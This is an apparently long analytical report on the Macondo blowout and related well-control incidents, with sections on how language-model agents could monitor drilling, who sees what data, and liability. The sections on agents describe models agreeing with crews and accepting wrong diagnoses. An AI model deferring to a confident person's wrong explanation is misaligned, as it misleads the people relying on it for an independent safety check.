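The chief counsel's team compared the two lines to straws in one glass of water. Both were open to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure, and a difference of 1,400 psi meant that something was blocking one of them. A blocked line reads zero whatever the pressure below it. The most likely cause is the spacer. BP had made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, and used 454 barrels instead of the typical 200 because it could legally dump fluid that had been through the well into the sea, but would have had to bring unused material ashore as hazardous waste. A wrongly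 closed valve, leftover mud or gas frozen into hydrates could also have blocked the line.

According to one set of interview notes, Vidrine asked whether the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe should also appear on the kill line. It should have, whether the cause was a leaking reservoir or a bladder effect, so the kill line could not have distinguished the two. Its reading of zero contradicted both explanations, but the group accepted it as a pass.

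### Why it satisfied experienced people

The CSB counted 80 minutes of discussion about the mismatch and found no sign in the survivors' testimony that anyone raised the possibility of a leak. It attributes this to confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for what one already believes. The crew had reasons to believe the well was sound. They had overcome several mud losses and at least two kicks in it. BP and Halliburton staff thought the cement job had gone well. Vidrine recalled taking part in about 50 negative tests, none of which failed. Anderson's last appraisal described him as a leader who consistently made good decisions. The CSB notes that people accept an explanation more readily when a respected colleague backs it and the alternative would be expensive.

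Fatigue and distraction are weaker explanations. Revette was on the 20th day of a 21-day stint, and visiting executives toured the crowded drill shack during the test. But the executives stayed about five minutes, and the CSB could not establish that either factor changed the outcome.

The CSB also warns against hindsight, since almost any decision looks foolish once the well has blown out. The chief counsel's team is harsher and says the readings weren't ambiguous. Both can be right, because the crew had nothing to compare the readings with. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and one of the written instructions said only to conduct it. Nobody had written down what pressure or volume to expect, or what would count as a failure, and Kaluza admitted they hadn't discussed what to do if the well failed. He and Vidrine both described a pass in terms of flow or no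 flow. Vidrine later said he had been watching for changes in pressure, and that he took a steady 1,400 psi to mean no gas was coming up. But behind a closed valve, the pressure from a leaking reservoir also becomes steady once it has risen enough to balance the reservoir.

### What "passed" did to later readings

Once the group agreed that the well had passed, they stopped considering the 1,400 psi. Keith, the mudlogger, wasn't in the room and inferred that the well had passed because the crew had started to displace the riser. When strange pressures appeared after 9:30, the crew looked for the cause in the rig's valves and lines, which would be reasonable if the cement were known to be good.

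One person off the rig heard about the test in time. At 8:52, the minute the well began to flow according to BP's model, Vidrine spoke by phone with Mark Hafle, a BP drilling engineer in Houston who had the rig's data on his screen. According to notes from an interview that July, Hafle objected that a properly set up test can't show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line, and suggested trapped pressure or a misaligned valve. Vidrine replied that he was fully satisfied, having watched the kill line for 30 minutes without seeing a drip. Hafle assumed that Vidrine knew something he didn't and dropped the objection. Notes from a May interview record no such objection, so the July account may be too favorable to him. If the July account is accurate, Hafle made a correct objection nearly an hour before the explosion, but it had no effect.

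Something similar had happened at two other wells within the previous thirteen months. On 7 March 2009 PTTEP Australasia, the operator of the Montara field in the Timor Sea, cemented the casing of a well called H1. According to the Montara Commission of Inquiry (2010), the crew then tested the casing by pumping in 9.25 barrels and raising the pressure to about 4,000 psi. When they released the pressure, 16.5 barrels came back. The valves at the bottom, which should let cement go down but not return, had evidently failed, and the extra 7.25 barrels or so had come up through them.

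The crew pumped all 16.5 barrels back. The first 7.25 returned the cement to where it had been. The other 9.25 were seawater, which went into a stretch of casing that holds only about 6.5 barrels and flushed out cement that was supposed to block the reservoir. In another clue, the pressure stopped at 1,300 psi instead of climbing back to 4,000. David Doeg, who ran the cement pump for Halliburton, told a drilling engineer that something wasn't right, though he didn't know what.

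The crew closed the well, waited for the cement to set, and released the pressure again. No more fluid came back, which reassured everybody. The Montara Commission of Inquiry pointed out that a lack of flow didn't mean the valves had started working or the cement was sound. Another test at 4,000 psi would probably have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. PTTEP's supervisor, Mr Treasure, wrote "good job well done" on a cementing report that recorded the whole sequence in a table and a graph. He later agreed that the unresolved problem was obvious from the report. Similar information went to managers on shore at PTTEP and the rig's owner, and as far as the inquiry could find, nobody raised the subject again.

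Five months later, the rig returned and the crew removed the cap above that cement. At 5:30 the next morning, 21 August, the well released 40 to 60 barrels. The flow subsided, and the rig's manager gave the all clear at 5:55. At 7:23 the well blew out. All 69 people escaped safely, but oil and gas flowed for more than ten weeks. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Selected cementing recommendations from the Montara report* (2010) reports that the inquiry recommended always re-testing the cement after a failure like this and considering other kinds of test. It argues that guidance on negative tests should come first. According to the Australian Government's *Montara Commission of Inquiry* page, the government implemented 92 of the inquiry's 105 recommendations.

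On 23 December 2009 the *Sedco 711*, a Transocean rig working for Shell in the North Sea, came close to the same outcome. The barrier was a mechanical valve deep in the well. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* reports that the crew had tested it from above and then with the pressure lowered, and that both tests were counted as successes. The well began to flow while the crew was replacing the mud with seawater. Mud came over the rig floor and gas reached the room where the crew cleans the mud, but the blowout preventer closed and held. Transocean argued that the incident was irrelevant to Macondo because the barrier was of a different type. The National Commission called the differences "largely cosmetic". Transocean's own warnings about the incident never reached the *Deepwater Horizon*'s crew.

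At Macondo the test failed and people called it a pass. On the *Sedco 711*, the valve may have held during the test and given way afterwards, in which case a better reading of the test would not have caught the problem. The lesson there is to keep watching after a test passes. *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Fox News, said that the crew had trusted the tests too much and stopped looking for signs of trouble.

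How far a pass should reassure anyone depends on how easily a bad well can get one. The Montara inquiry cites a Halliburton study of 4,000 wells in the Gulf of Mexico, in which about one casing in six needed repairs at the bottom after cementing. If sound cement always passes, and a share *m* of bad cement passes as well, then:

chance of a leak after a pass = (1/6 × m) ÷ (1/6 × m + 5/6)

If the test lets through one bad job in 20, a pass leaves about a 1% chance of a leak. If the crew can talk itself into passing half of the bad jobs, the chance is 9%. An agent that reads only "negative test: passed" in the log can't tell which case it is in. It needs the test's pressures and volumes, and should check them again when the well next behaves oddly.

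### What language-model agents do in drilling

Most agents that drilling companies and researchers have described so far work on records, as the products from SLB, Kwantis and DeepIQ do. *TADI* (Lu, 2026) connects a language model to twelve tools for searching data from Equinor's Volve field, including 1,759 daily drilling reports and some real-time measurements. An earlier system used a GPT model to pull information on more than 200 wells for engineers planning new ones (Drilling Contractor, 2024). The Society of Petroleum Engineers worked with Aramco and i2k Connect on a language model tuned on the society's technical papers, and the model was ready in 2025, according to JPT's *Energizing Tomorrow*.

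Pions, a Norwegian company formerly named eDrilling, claims more for its agent, Ida. Ida consists of smaller agents for jobs such as simulation, monitoring and well control, and it can pass a question to a person when it needs to. In *Agentic AI system functions as autonomous drilling engineer*, the chief executive, Toni Fadnes, told Hurtado that the system is accurate because it combines data with physics and "understands the logic" of the process. Operators and drilling contractors are piloting it through internships for junior drilling engineers, which presumably means juniors work alongside it. The article gives no results. Juniors may also be the wrong people to catch an impossible explanation. When the trainee at Macondo asked about the bladder effect, an experienced man reassured him.

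An agent working on records could plausibly have caught the failure at Montara. The evidence was in writing, one subtraction would have revealed the problem, and there were five months in which to do it. But the report also contained the supervisor's verdict, "good job well done", and an agent asked to summarise it might well have repeated that verdict and left out the 16.5 barrels.

### Fluent explanations that can't be true

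By 2026, drilling specialists were warning that language models will explain a well's behavior in ways that sound right but are physically impossible. If someone enters the wrong mud weight into a conventional simulation, the predicted pressure drifts away from the gauge reading, and an engineer can see the gap. A language model with wrong or missing information may instead write a plausible explanation that fits any gauge reading, with nothing to show that it is wrong. The danger is greatest early in a kick, when the signs are ambiguous and a harmless explanation is easy to find.

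The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Conventional software can also fail silently, as a Kalman filter does when it adjusts to a slow kick, and people can also produce fluent nonsense, such as the bladder effect. The main worry with current models is missing information rather than ignorance of physics, since they can do the calculations in this section. A model that doesn't know that spacer leaked below the preventer, or that the riser level held steady after 5:10, can reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

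Lopes and colleagues' experiment on producing oil wells gives a rough idea of how an agent responds to someone else's theory. By their percentages, the agent accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong diagnoses they gave it to check. A theory that an experienced toolpusher has fitted to the readings would be harder to reject than those random diagnoses.

### Would an agent have challenged Anderson?

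An AI agent would have had several advantages over the people in the drill shack. It would have lost nothing by declaring the test a failure, whereas the crew faced more work on a well they thought they had finished. Laughter could not have embarrassed it. It could have compared 2,325 psi with 1,587, and 15 barrels with five, before anyone proposed a theory. It could also have searched the technical literature for the bladder effect and found nothing, which should have cast some doubt on the two men's claim that it happened all the time.

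Other factors would also have made the agent more likely to agree with the crew. Much of its information would have come from them, and they were saying that experienced people had seen this before. Models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the person they are talking to. If the agent had learned from past tests, its experience would have resembled Vidrine's 50 passes in a row, and a program that explained away every odd reading would have been right nearly every time. The correct explanation also required two faults at once, bad cement and a blocked kill line, so an agent that looks for a single cause could easily have settled on a faulty gauge.

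The evidence suggests that an agent with the pressures, the volumes and the riser level would probably have objected, while one that had only the crew's account of them would probably have agreed. Whether an objection would have mattered is less clear. Hafle apparently raised one but dropped it when Vidrine sounded sure. An agent that stated its doubt once and then recorded the human's answer as the resolution would have done no better.

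### Checks, rivals and a blind second opinion

Software can test an agent's explanation against physics before anyone sees it. Checking only the size of the pressure would have passed the bladder effect, since 1,400 is close to 1,587, but counting the barrels would have ruled it out. The software therefore has to work out everything the explanation implies, including what should happen to the fluid levels and when somebody opens a valve.

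A list of rival explanations is more useful if each comes with a prediction that the crew can test. For the 1,400 psi it might have looked like this:

| Explanation | Drill pipe after the crew releases the pressure | Riser level | Kill line, if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir leaking past the cement | Pressure returns, too much fluid comes out | Steady | Same as drill pipe |
| Mud leaking down past the preventer | Pressure returns, too much fluid comes out | Falls | Same as drill pipe |
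| Pressure trapped in the pipe | Stays at zero | Steady | Zero |
| Bladder effect | Stays at zero | Steady | Same as drill pipe |
| What the crew saw | Pressure returned, too much fluid came out | Steady after the repair | Zero |

Only a leak from the reservoir explains the evidence from the drill pipe and the riser, and a blockage explains the evidence from the kill line. The National Academies concluded that releasing the drill pipe pressure once more at the end of the test would probably have revealed the connection to the reservoir. This would have taken minutes, and it would have been a fair test of Anderson's theory, under which the gauge would have stayed at zero.

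A list of possible explanations helps only if it includes the right one. Lopes and colleagues' agent, working alone, left the right fault out of its top three more than a third of the time. When an agent interprets a test of a barrier, a rule should require its list to include "the barrier has failed", however unlikely the agent thinks that is.

The agent should also form its view before it hears the crew's. It still needs to know what the crew is doing, so it should get their actions and measurements first and their interpretations afterward. "We opened the kill line at 6:40" is an action, and "it's the bladder effect" is an interpretation. Some messages combine the two, such as "the preventer was leaking and we fixed it" or "the test passed". For these the agent needs the riser levels and pressures themselves, or it will adopt the crew's conclusion without realizing it.

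Some of the protection doesn't require AI. The National Academies recommended setting the pass criteria for every barrier test beforehand and having someone independent and competent promptly review the test. Poor criteria could still let a failed test pass. At Macondo, the permit called for a test on the kill line, and Vidrine could say that the kill line had shown no flow for 30 minutes. A better rule would require zero pressure on every line open to the well and no more fluid returning than the calculation allows. A few lines of ordinary code could apply this rule, and they would have returned a failure each time at Macondo.

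Developers can test with fairly little effort whether an agent would repeat a crew's mistake. Macondo's numbers are no use for this, because a current model has very likely learned the answer. The test cases need different depths and fluids, a different blocked line, and notes in which someone described as the best on the rig offers a wrong theory. They should also include wells where the odd pressure is harmless, to expose an agent that rejects every explanation.

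## Information and responsibility divided among several companies

BP's engineers knew before the negative pressure test that the cement job at Macondo had been difficult. Transocean knew, from the near-blowout on the *Sedco 711* four months earlier, that a barrier can pass its test and then fail. Sperry's mudloggers knew that other work on the rig was interfering with their readings. Very little of this information reached the men who had to interpret the pressures on 20 April 2010.

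A monitoring agent on a rig today would join the same kind of arrangement, in which an oil company, a rig owner and several service firms each have their own staff, screens and contracts.

### Who could see what

The chief counsel's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced who received which data and what they were required to do with it.

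| Who | Company | Live data | Part in watching the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driller and assistant driller | Transocean | Both data systems, cameras | Watch at all times and respond |
| Mudlogger | Sperry (Halliburton) | Sperry's system, cameras | Watch and tell the driller |
| Toolpusher | Transocean | The drillers' screens | Supervise the driller |
| Senior toolpusher, rig manager | Transocean | Screens in their offices | Help when called |
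| Well site leader | BP | Both systems and cameras, in his office | Oversee the whole job |
| Houston office | BP | Sperry's system | None |
| Part-owners of the well | Anadarko, MOEX | Sperry's system | None |
| Houston and Lafayette offices | Sperry | Sperry's system | None |
| Offices ashore | Transocean | Nothing | None |

Anyone who suspected a kick had to phone the driller, because he knew the most about what the rig was doing and could respond. He was also running the job and keeping notes for the daily report. Keith, the mudlogger, had no controls, so he could only phone. He worked for Sperry, reported to BP's well site leader, and depended on Transocean's drillers to tell him what they were doing that affected his readings.

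BP's well site leaders could leave minute-by-minute monitoring to others, though some did it themselves during critical work. The chief counsel's team thought Vidrine should have done so that night.

The official accounts disagree about whether Keith, the mudlogger who served as a second monitor, could see Transocean's data. The chief counsel's team listed a readout of Transocean's numbers among his displays. The federal court in New Orleans found in its September 2014 ruling on the disaster that the mudloggers did not have Transocean's system. If the court was right, Keith had no access to the only meter still measuring the flow after 9:10 p.m.

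Nobody ashore was watching the live data for kicks. BP had a conference room in Houston for each of its Gulf wells, with screens showing the data, but people mostly used these rooms for meetings. BP and its partners seem to have used the data to study the rock, and Sperry used it to check its own service.

BP said that people ashore can't interpret the readings without knowing what the rig is doing, and Hopkins agreed. The chief counsel's team replied that this problem could be overcome, and that BP's own plan for the ERA Advisor assumed it could be. The argument BP and Hopkins made is reasonable for the tank levels. But Sperry's feed also showed the drill pipe pressure rising after 9:08 while the pumps were off, and an engineer in Houston could have seen that something was wrong without phoning anyone.

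### Warnings that stopped partway

When the crew announced that it would pump mud to a supply boat, Cathleenia Willis, the mudlogger on the earlier shift, told assistant driller Donald Clark that this would limit her ability to monitor the pits. Clark said he would deal with it but never got back to her. According to Hopkins, someone also promised to tell her when the transfer was over so that she could start monitoring again, and nobody did. Keith had similar worries about the evening's work but kept them to himself. He later told an inquiry that he had believed there was nothing he could do.

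At 8:34 the drill crew switched the returns to another pit without telling Keith. He noticed that the volume in the active pits was slowly rising and phoned a mud engineer, Leo Lindner, who told him about the sand traps. Keith usually got a true answer when he asked, but he had to notice something odd before he knew to ask.

BP's engineers in Houston knew of more risks. They had chosen a foamed cement, a smaller volume than normal and a slow pumping rate. They had also used fewer centralizers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole, than Halliburton's computer model called for. According to the court, Hafle, who later questioned the negative test by phone, thought the design was on the "ragged edge". Nobody stressed these risks to the well site leaders or the drill crew. The chief counsel's team doubted that a warning would have improved the monitoring in the last two hours, since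 the crew would probably have dismissed it once the test had been judged a success. A warning could have mattered more during the test, when the group was choosing between a leak and a harmless explanation.

Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, and David Sims, one of the managers responsible for Macondo, were visiting the rig at that point. Both were engineers, but the well site leaders didn't ask either of them for help. Five days after the blowout, O'Bryan saw Kaluza's email defending the bladder effect and replied with several hundred question marks.

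BP had no rule requiring the well site leaders to ask for a second opinion. Its communications plan listed occasions for calling Houston but did not specifically cover this test. Mark Bly, who led BP's investigation, described calling as "sort of the behavior that we expect from people." BP apparently made the call compulsory afterward.

Hafle raised his objection in a call with Vidrine at 8:52, but the court found no evidence that Vidrine told the drill crew about it. The court also found that repeating the test at any time in the half hour after the call would have prevented the blowout, because the crew would have begun by stopping the pumps and closing the annular preventer. BP's investigators knew about the call but left it out of their report. They testified that it wasn't a cause because it came after the group had accepted the test. The court didn't believe this explanation and inferred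 that they had wanted to spare BP further blame.

Transocean already knew what had gone wrong on the *Sedco 711*, where the incident led to 11 days of extra work and cost the company more than £5 million. In March 2010 its North Sea toolpushers held a conference call about a presentation that included the warning "tested barriers can fail". On 5 April it issued an advisory listing what crews should work out before replacing heavy fluid with lighter fluid, including the volumes to pump, the position of each fluid, the expected pressures and the point at which the well would become underbalanced. A crew that had done this at Macondo would have known what the drill pipe pressure should be.

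Transocean limited the advisory to completion work and posted it online without telling the *Deepwater Horizon*'s crew. On 14 April it sent a fuller version, but only to its North Sea rigs. Paul Johnson, Transocean's manager for the *Deepwater Horizon*, told investigators that he had not known on 20 April that monitoring the displaced volume alone was inadequate.

Hopkins dates one such advisory to April 2001, but this is probably a mistake, because the wording he quotes almost exactly matches the advisory of 5 April 2010. The earlier date would mean that Transocean had neglected the lesson for nine years.

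A language-model agent could do some of this work well. Before a displacement, it could search a company's files for every incident in which a crew had replaced mud with seawater, whatever heading it was filed under. But the advisory belonged to Transocean, the list of cement risks to BP, and the final laboratory tests of the cement to Halliburton. An agent with access to one company's files could have found only one of the three.

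### Why a second watcher added so little

Companies pay for a second watcher because two people should miss less than one. Hopkins makes the general case for having several defences, which is that none is perfect but the chance of all of them failing together is tiny. That holds only if they fail for different reasons:

chance that both miss a kick = c + (1 − c) × q²

c is the chance that something hides the kick from both watchers, and q is the chance that a given watcher misses it for a reason that doesn't affect the other. The figures below are illustrative.

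| Watchers | c | q | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Two, with nothing in common | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Two, sharing the same data | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, sharing the same data and relying on each other | 5% | 25% | 11% |

Two watchers who share data and each relax because the other is watching do slightly worse than one attentive person. Adding more people can't bring the result below c, however careful they are.

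At Macondo, c was large because the driller and the mudlogger shared most of their sensors and the same jobs on the rig distorted both their readings.

The drillers apparently trusted Keith's report of no flow at 9:08, and Keith trusted the drillers' explanations for his odd readings. One explanation was that they were staggering the pumps, which Keith had never come across before, according to Hopkins.

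The negative pressure test had the same weakness. BP said its well site leaders deferred to Anderson, while Transocean later argued that its driller and toolpusher were only "tradesmen" who were not competent to interpret the test and had relied on BP to do so. If both accounts are right, nobody was judging the test. The court doubted BP's version and thought Kaluza was more likely than Anderson to have come up with the bladder effect explanation.

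Contractors deferred in other matters too. A Weatherford technician described the usual attitude as "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, was the obvious person to suggest scanning the cement from inside the casing as a further check, but he later explained that he "was never asked".

### Whether an agent would be an independent check

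An agent doesn't take breaks or get called away to a broken pump, so it could lower q a lot. Suppose it missed only 1% of kicks for reasons that didn't also affect the person beside it, and that person had relaxed and now missed 25%. With c still at 5%, the chance that both would miss a kick would be about 5%, the same as with two attentive people. To do better, the agent needs information that the person doesn't have.

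The best source of information would be a new sensor. The chief counsel's team suggested putting detectors in the blowout preventer or the wellhead to find oil and gas before they enter the riser, but found no evidence that anyone in the industry had tried to adapt the sensors in drilling tools to do this. Separate calculations also help, because an agent that adds up the volumes in every tank on the rig isn't misled by the trip tank, even though it reads the same gauges as the driller.

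Other kinds of dependence are harder to see. If two companies build agents on the same general-purpose language model, both agents may accept the same wrong explanation. A supplier that sells both the pump-control software and the well-monitoring agent may build the same mistaken assumption into both. If a language model writes the displacement procedure and the monitoring agent uses that procedure to calculate the expected pressure, any error in the procedure carries over into the agent's calculation.

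Companies can measure how independent an agent's mistakes are from a drill crew's. Suppose the crew and the agent each face the same 200 simulated kicks and each misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 12 in common, the agent adds much less safety than its 90% score suggests. A supplier that reports only the agent's own score leaves out the number of shared misses, which is the figure a buyer needs most.

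### One engineer watching more rigs

ADNOC and SLB's monitoring platform collects live data from ADNOC's whole rig fleet in one place. Engineers can now support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight", according to MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026). The article also reports that the platform reduces engineering effort by 30–40%, shortens incident response times by 4 to 12 hours and avoids up to one or two days of rig downtime. These are company claims, and the article doesn't describe how they were measured.

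The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If each rig takes 30–40% less effort, an engineer can cover 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs, but covering two to three times as many would require a cut of 50–67%. The two figures may measure different kinds of work, but part of the increase could also come from giving each rig less attention.

Suppose an engineer watching for kicks looks at each well in turn for five minutes. With four rigs, the engineer returns to each well every 20 minutes, and with 12 rigs, every hour. At Macondo, gas reached the riser 46 minutes after the well began to flow, so an engineer with 12 rigs depends on the software to identify which well needs attention. At one false alarm per rig every two days, 12 rigs would also generate about six a day.

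None of the published figures concerns kicks. The savings of 4 to 12 hours seem to come from problems that develop more slowly, and one engineer with good software could plausibly do the work of two on those. ADNOC also has fewer company boundaries to cross than BP did, because its own subsidiaries own the rigs and operate the wells. Putting all the live data in one place would have solved one problem at Macondo, where Transocean's readings never left the rig. But it wouldn't necessarily make the engineer a second watcher for kicks. If the drill crew believes that someone ashore is watching their well, and that person is looking at another rig, the crew may be worse off than with no one ashore.

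### When suppliers' agents disagree

Several companies may each have software on the same well, and these systems still don't exchange data easily. Drilling Contractor (2025) reports that automation from different makers, running on different code, has trouble communicating with the driller and other components. Halliburton has built a common platform to link such systems. DigiWells, a Norwegian research centre, describes another platform, developed with the Society of Petroleum Engineers, that converts well data from any company into a common form.

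Keith could have learned about the pit switch from a shared platform. The chief counsel's team wanted displays to automatically alert mudloggers to such changes. But agents that receive the same data may still reach different conclusions.

Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* describes work on this problem by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute. Mihai points out that systems built on different data and models may judge the same situation differently. She asks how software could detect and flag such disagreements automatically, which her team regards as a question for further work. Part of the difficulty is that one supplier's system can read only some of what another's is doing and has to estimate the rest.

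Suppose four agents had been monitoring Macondo at 9:12 p.m., when the returns were going overboard. Three of them, relying one each on Sperry's flow meter, the pit volumes and the gas sensors, would have found nothing wrong. Only the fourth, watching drill pipe pressure, would have reported a problem. The agents would have voted three to one that the well was healthy, even though the flow was bypassing the first three agents' sensors. Any system that flags such a conflict therefore has to show which readings each agent used and whether they were still valid.

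Checking for disagreement between agents doesn't catch an error they all make, such as wrongly attributing extra flow to the trip tank. Agents that control equipment can also disturb one another's readings. In managed pressure drilling, software that tightens the choke when flow-out rises may reduce the increase in flow that another company's kick detector relies on. The detector's supplier needs to know that the choke has moved and why.

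Mihai's team also argues that people in different jobs need different information. The driller needs to know how uncertain the data are and what the system is doing. A supervisor needs to know the system's limits and how the automated systems depend on one another. Too much information would make both less aware of the well, so designers have to leave some out.

The team illustrates the risks with three "what if" scenarios. In one, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data and the driller can't see enough to intervene in time. In another, the supervisor of an AI-based managed pressure system loses track of the well because they can't see the basis for the system's decisions. In the third, a language model writes plans that contain errors. These thought experiments show how such accidents could happen, but not how often. NORCE has also developed a method for handing control back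 to people safely.

Keith was an outside checker, neither driller nor supervisor, and he mainly needed to know what had changed on the rig since he last looked. An agent in his position would need the same.

### What US rules require

Since 29 April 2019, US rules have required real-time monitoring of well operations that use a subsea blowout preventer, use a surface one on a floating facility, or take place at very high pressures and temperatures. *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)*, from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator, lists these conditions. The requirement came from a 2016 rule that drew on the Macondo investigations, according to the *Regulatory Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. BSEE revised it in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019).

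As of July 2026, *Well Operations and Equipment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to monitor its wells with an "independent, automatic, and continuous" system. The system must cover the blowout preventer's controls, the circulating fluid and, if there are tools at the bottom of the well, the conditions there. The company must transmit the data as it gathers them and "have the capability to monitor the data, using qualified personnel". It also needs a written plan that covers those people's qualifications, how they communicate with the rig, and what happens if the link fails.

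The section doesn't require anyone to be ashore, limit how many wells one person may watch, or specify which readings should prompt a call to the rig. It also doesn't define "independent", so a system like Sperry's might qualify even though it took most of its readings from the rig owner's sensors. On a narrow reading, a company could comply with automatic software and a room of qualified people who rarely looked at the screens, which is close to what BP had in 2010.

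For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires that the company be able to monitor the data onshore and that the people monitoring it be able to contact the rig. A 2015 draft of that rule, which the National Academies reprinted, would have required qualified staff to monitor the data onshore, but the final version requires only the ability to do so.

Two other provisions address Macondo more directly. Before a crew makes a well underbalanced by replacing heavy fluid, the company must get approval for a step-by-step procedure that includes how the crew will monitor the volumes and rates of fluid going in and coming out. A crew following that procedure could hardly send the returning fluid overboard without measuring it some other way. The company must also get approval for the criteria for passing a negative pressure test.

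The rules still give the main responsibility to people on the rig. A toolpusher, the operator's representative or a member of the rig crew must keep continuous surveillance on the rig floor, so an agent can't take over that duty. The duty lapses once the company has secured the well with preventers, plugs or packers. That exception assumes the barrier works, and the Macondo crew wrongly believed the cement had worked.

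In February 2026, BSEE proposed changes to its 2023 well control rule (*Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2026), including giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. The 90-day limit was still in force in July.

### Who answers for a missed warning

In 2014 the court assigned 67% of the fault for Macondo to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. It found that BP had been reckless and the other two negligent.

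BP's share was the largest partly because it had the final say on the negative pressure test and had chosen the unusual spacer that probably blocked the kill line. It had also allowed the other work that spoiled the readings and not given the crew a schedule of the pressures to expect. The court noted that BP made its mistakes over days, with time to think, while Transocean's crew had to react quickly. Transocean's share reflected its part in misreading the test, the missed pressure rise at 9:08, the lack of a flow check after 9:30, the decision to send the gas to the separator, and poor maintenance of the preventer.

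Halliburton's 3% of the fault was only for a monitoring failure: Keith didn't notice the pressure rise between 9:08 and 9:14, which the drillers also missed. The court called the company's conduct over the cement egregious but assigned no fault for it, because it found that the unstable foam hadn't caused the blowout. The court also held that both contractors had broken the federal rule on keeping wells under control, so the duty applied to a company that had only been monitoring the well.

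No court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent that missed a kick, but the 2014 reasoning gives a rough idea of how a court might rule.

| How the warning fails | What resembled it at Macondo | Who would probably bear most of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobs make the agent's readings useless | Returns sent overboard, trip tanks emptied | Oil company, if it allowed them |
| The agent lacks the best sensor | Transocean's flow meter, missing from Sperry's feed | Oil company and rig owner |
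| The agent has the data and raises no alarm | The pressure rise from 9:08 to 9:14 | Rig owner, with a smaller share for the supplier |
| The agent warns the driller, who carries on | The drillers' response after 9:30 | Rig owner |
| The agent warns an engineer ashore, who lets it drop | Hafle's call to Vidrine | The engineer's employer |

The oil company appears often because it decides how the work is organised, and buying an agent doesn't change that. But the agent's supplier could bear a larger share of the responsibility than Halliburton did. The court excused everyone for missing the rise of 100 psi between 9:01 and 9:08, because a reasonable person watching data scroll across a screen might overlook it. Software wouldn't miss the rise for that reason, so a court might well expect an agent to catch it. If the agent's log showed that it detected the rise at 9:05 and rated it too minor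 to report, the supplier would have to defend the threshold.

The oil company could be more exposed too. The court thought BP's conduct deserved punitive damages but couldn't award them, because binding precedent required the recklessness to come from company policy or a policy-making official. Vidrine and Hafle weren't policy-making officials. A head office decision to raise an alarm threshold on every rig, or to give each engineer 12 wells, looks much more like policy than one man's misreading of a gauge does.

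Contracts can shift the cost again, since drilling companies often agree in advance to cover one another's losses. A supplier protected in this way has less reason to worry about missed kicks, so the buyer should ask for test results instead of relying on the threat of a lawsuit.

Contracts could also specify who must respond to a warning. When BP's investigators asked Sims who was accountable for the company's drilling safety standards, he said it was "more like 'we are all accountable.'" An agent that sent each alarm to five offices in three companies would leave responsibility similarly unclear unless the contract required one named person to reply within a set time.

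## Who may stop the work or shut in the well

At 9:30 p.m. on 20 April 2010 the drillers on the *Deepwater Horizon* stopped the pumps because the drill pipe and the kill line showed different pressures. They left the well open while they tried to work out why, instead of closing the blowout preventer. The chief counsel's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that closing it before investigating would have prevented the blowout, because the oil and gas had not yet reached the riser.

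Revette, the driller, didn't need permission, since securing the well was part of his job. But shutting it in because of an odd pressure would have gone beyond normal practice. A crew that suspects a kick checks for flow and shuts in the well, but an odd pressure often has another cause. Neither Revette nor Anderson, the toolpusher, seems to have suspected a kick, so they tried to explain the pressure. BOEMRE listed the crew's hesitance to shut in the well as only a "possible" contributing cause.

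How the crew responded depended on what they called the problem. An agent that reports "pressure anomaly" instead of "possible kick" could lead a crew to choose the slower response, even when its data are right.

### The right to stop work

Under stop-work authority, anyone on the Deepwater Horizon, whatever their rank, could have halted a task that looked unsafe. BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had some version of this policy, and Transocean's required workers to stop unsafe work. Every witness who testified to the joint federal investigation knew about the authority, but nobody used it on the day of the blowout. BOEMRE named the failure to stop work as a contributing cause.

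Keith, the mudlogger, had a reason to use his authority to stop the work. Picayune Item's *Mud activities made tech uncomfortable on BP rig* (2010) reported his testimony that the mud transfers had made him uncomfortable but that he never considered stopping the work. He thought BP's well site leader and the mud engineers were better placed to judge. They did know more about the operation, but they weren't watching his screens.

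Airlines have had similar trouble with junior staff who defer to senior ones. The CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) cites the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, in which recordings showed that lower-ranked crew hesitated to question their superiors. In 1981, United Airlines began training its crews to speak up. An AI agent has no rank to worry about, but Hafle's phone call shows that a correct objection from an equal can fail too.

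Using the right to stop work also depends on recognising a danger. In March 2010 auditors from Lloyd's Register found that most of the *Deepwater Horizon*'s crew felt comfortable identifying hazards, while their supervisors worried that "they don't know what they don't know". An agent could help by pointing out hazards the crew misses, and a person could then use their existing authority to stop the work.

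Since 2013, US rules have required oil companies to have a stop-work procedure. Workers must stop any activity that poses an "imminent risk or danger", which the rule defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. One named person on each facility holds "ultimate work authority" and decides when the danger has passed and work can resume.

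The CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) criticises the US stop-work rule on two grounds. The rule applies only when danger is imminent, but offshore safety relies on several barriers, so losing one should be enough to stop work. The rule also makes stopping work a duty, so a worker can face criticism for stopping the job and blame for not stopping it. Britain and Norway impose no such duty, and in Norway a safety representative who halts work isn't liable for the resulting losses.

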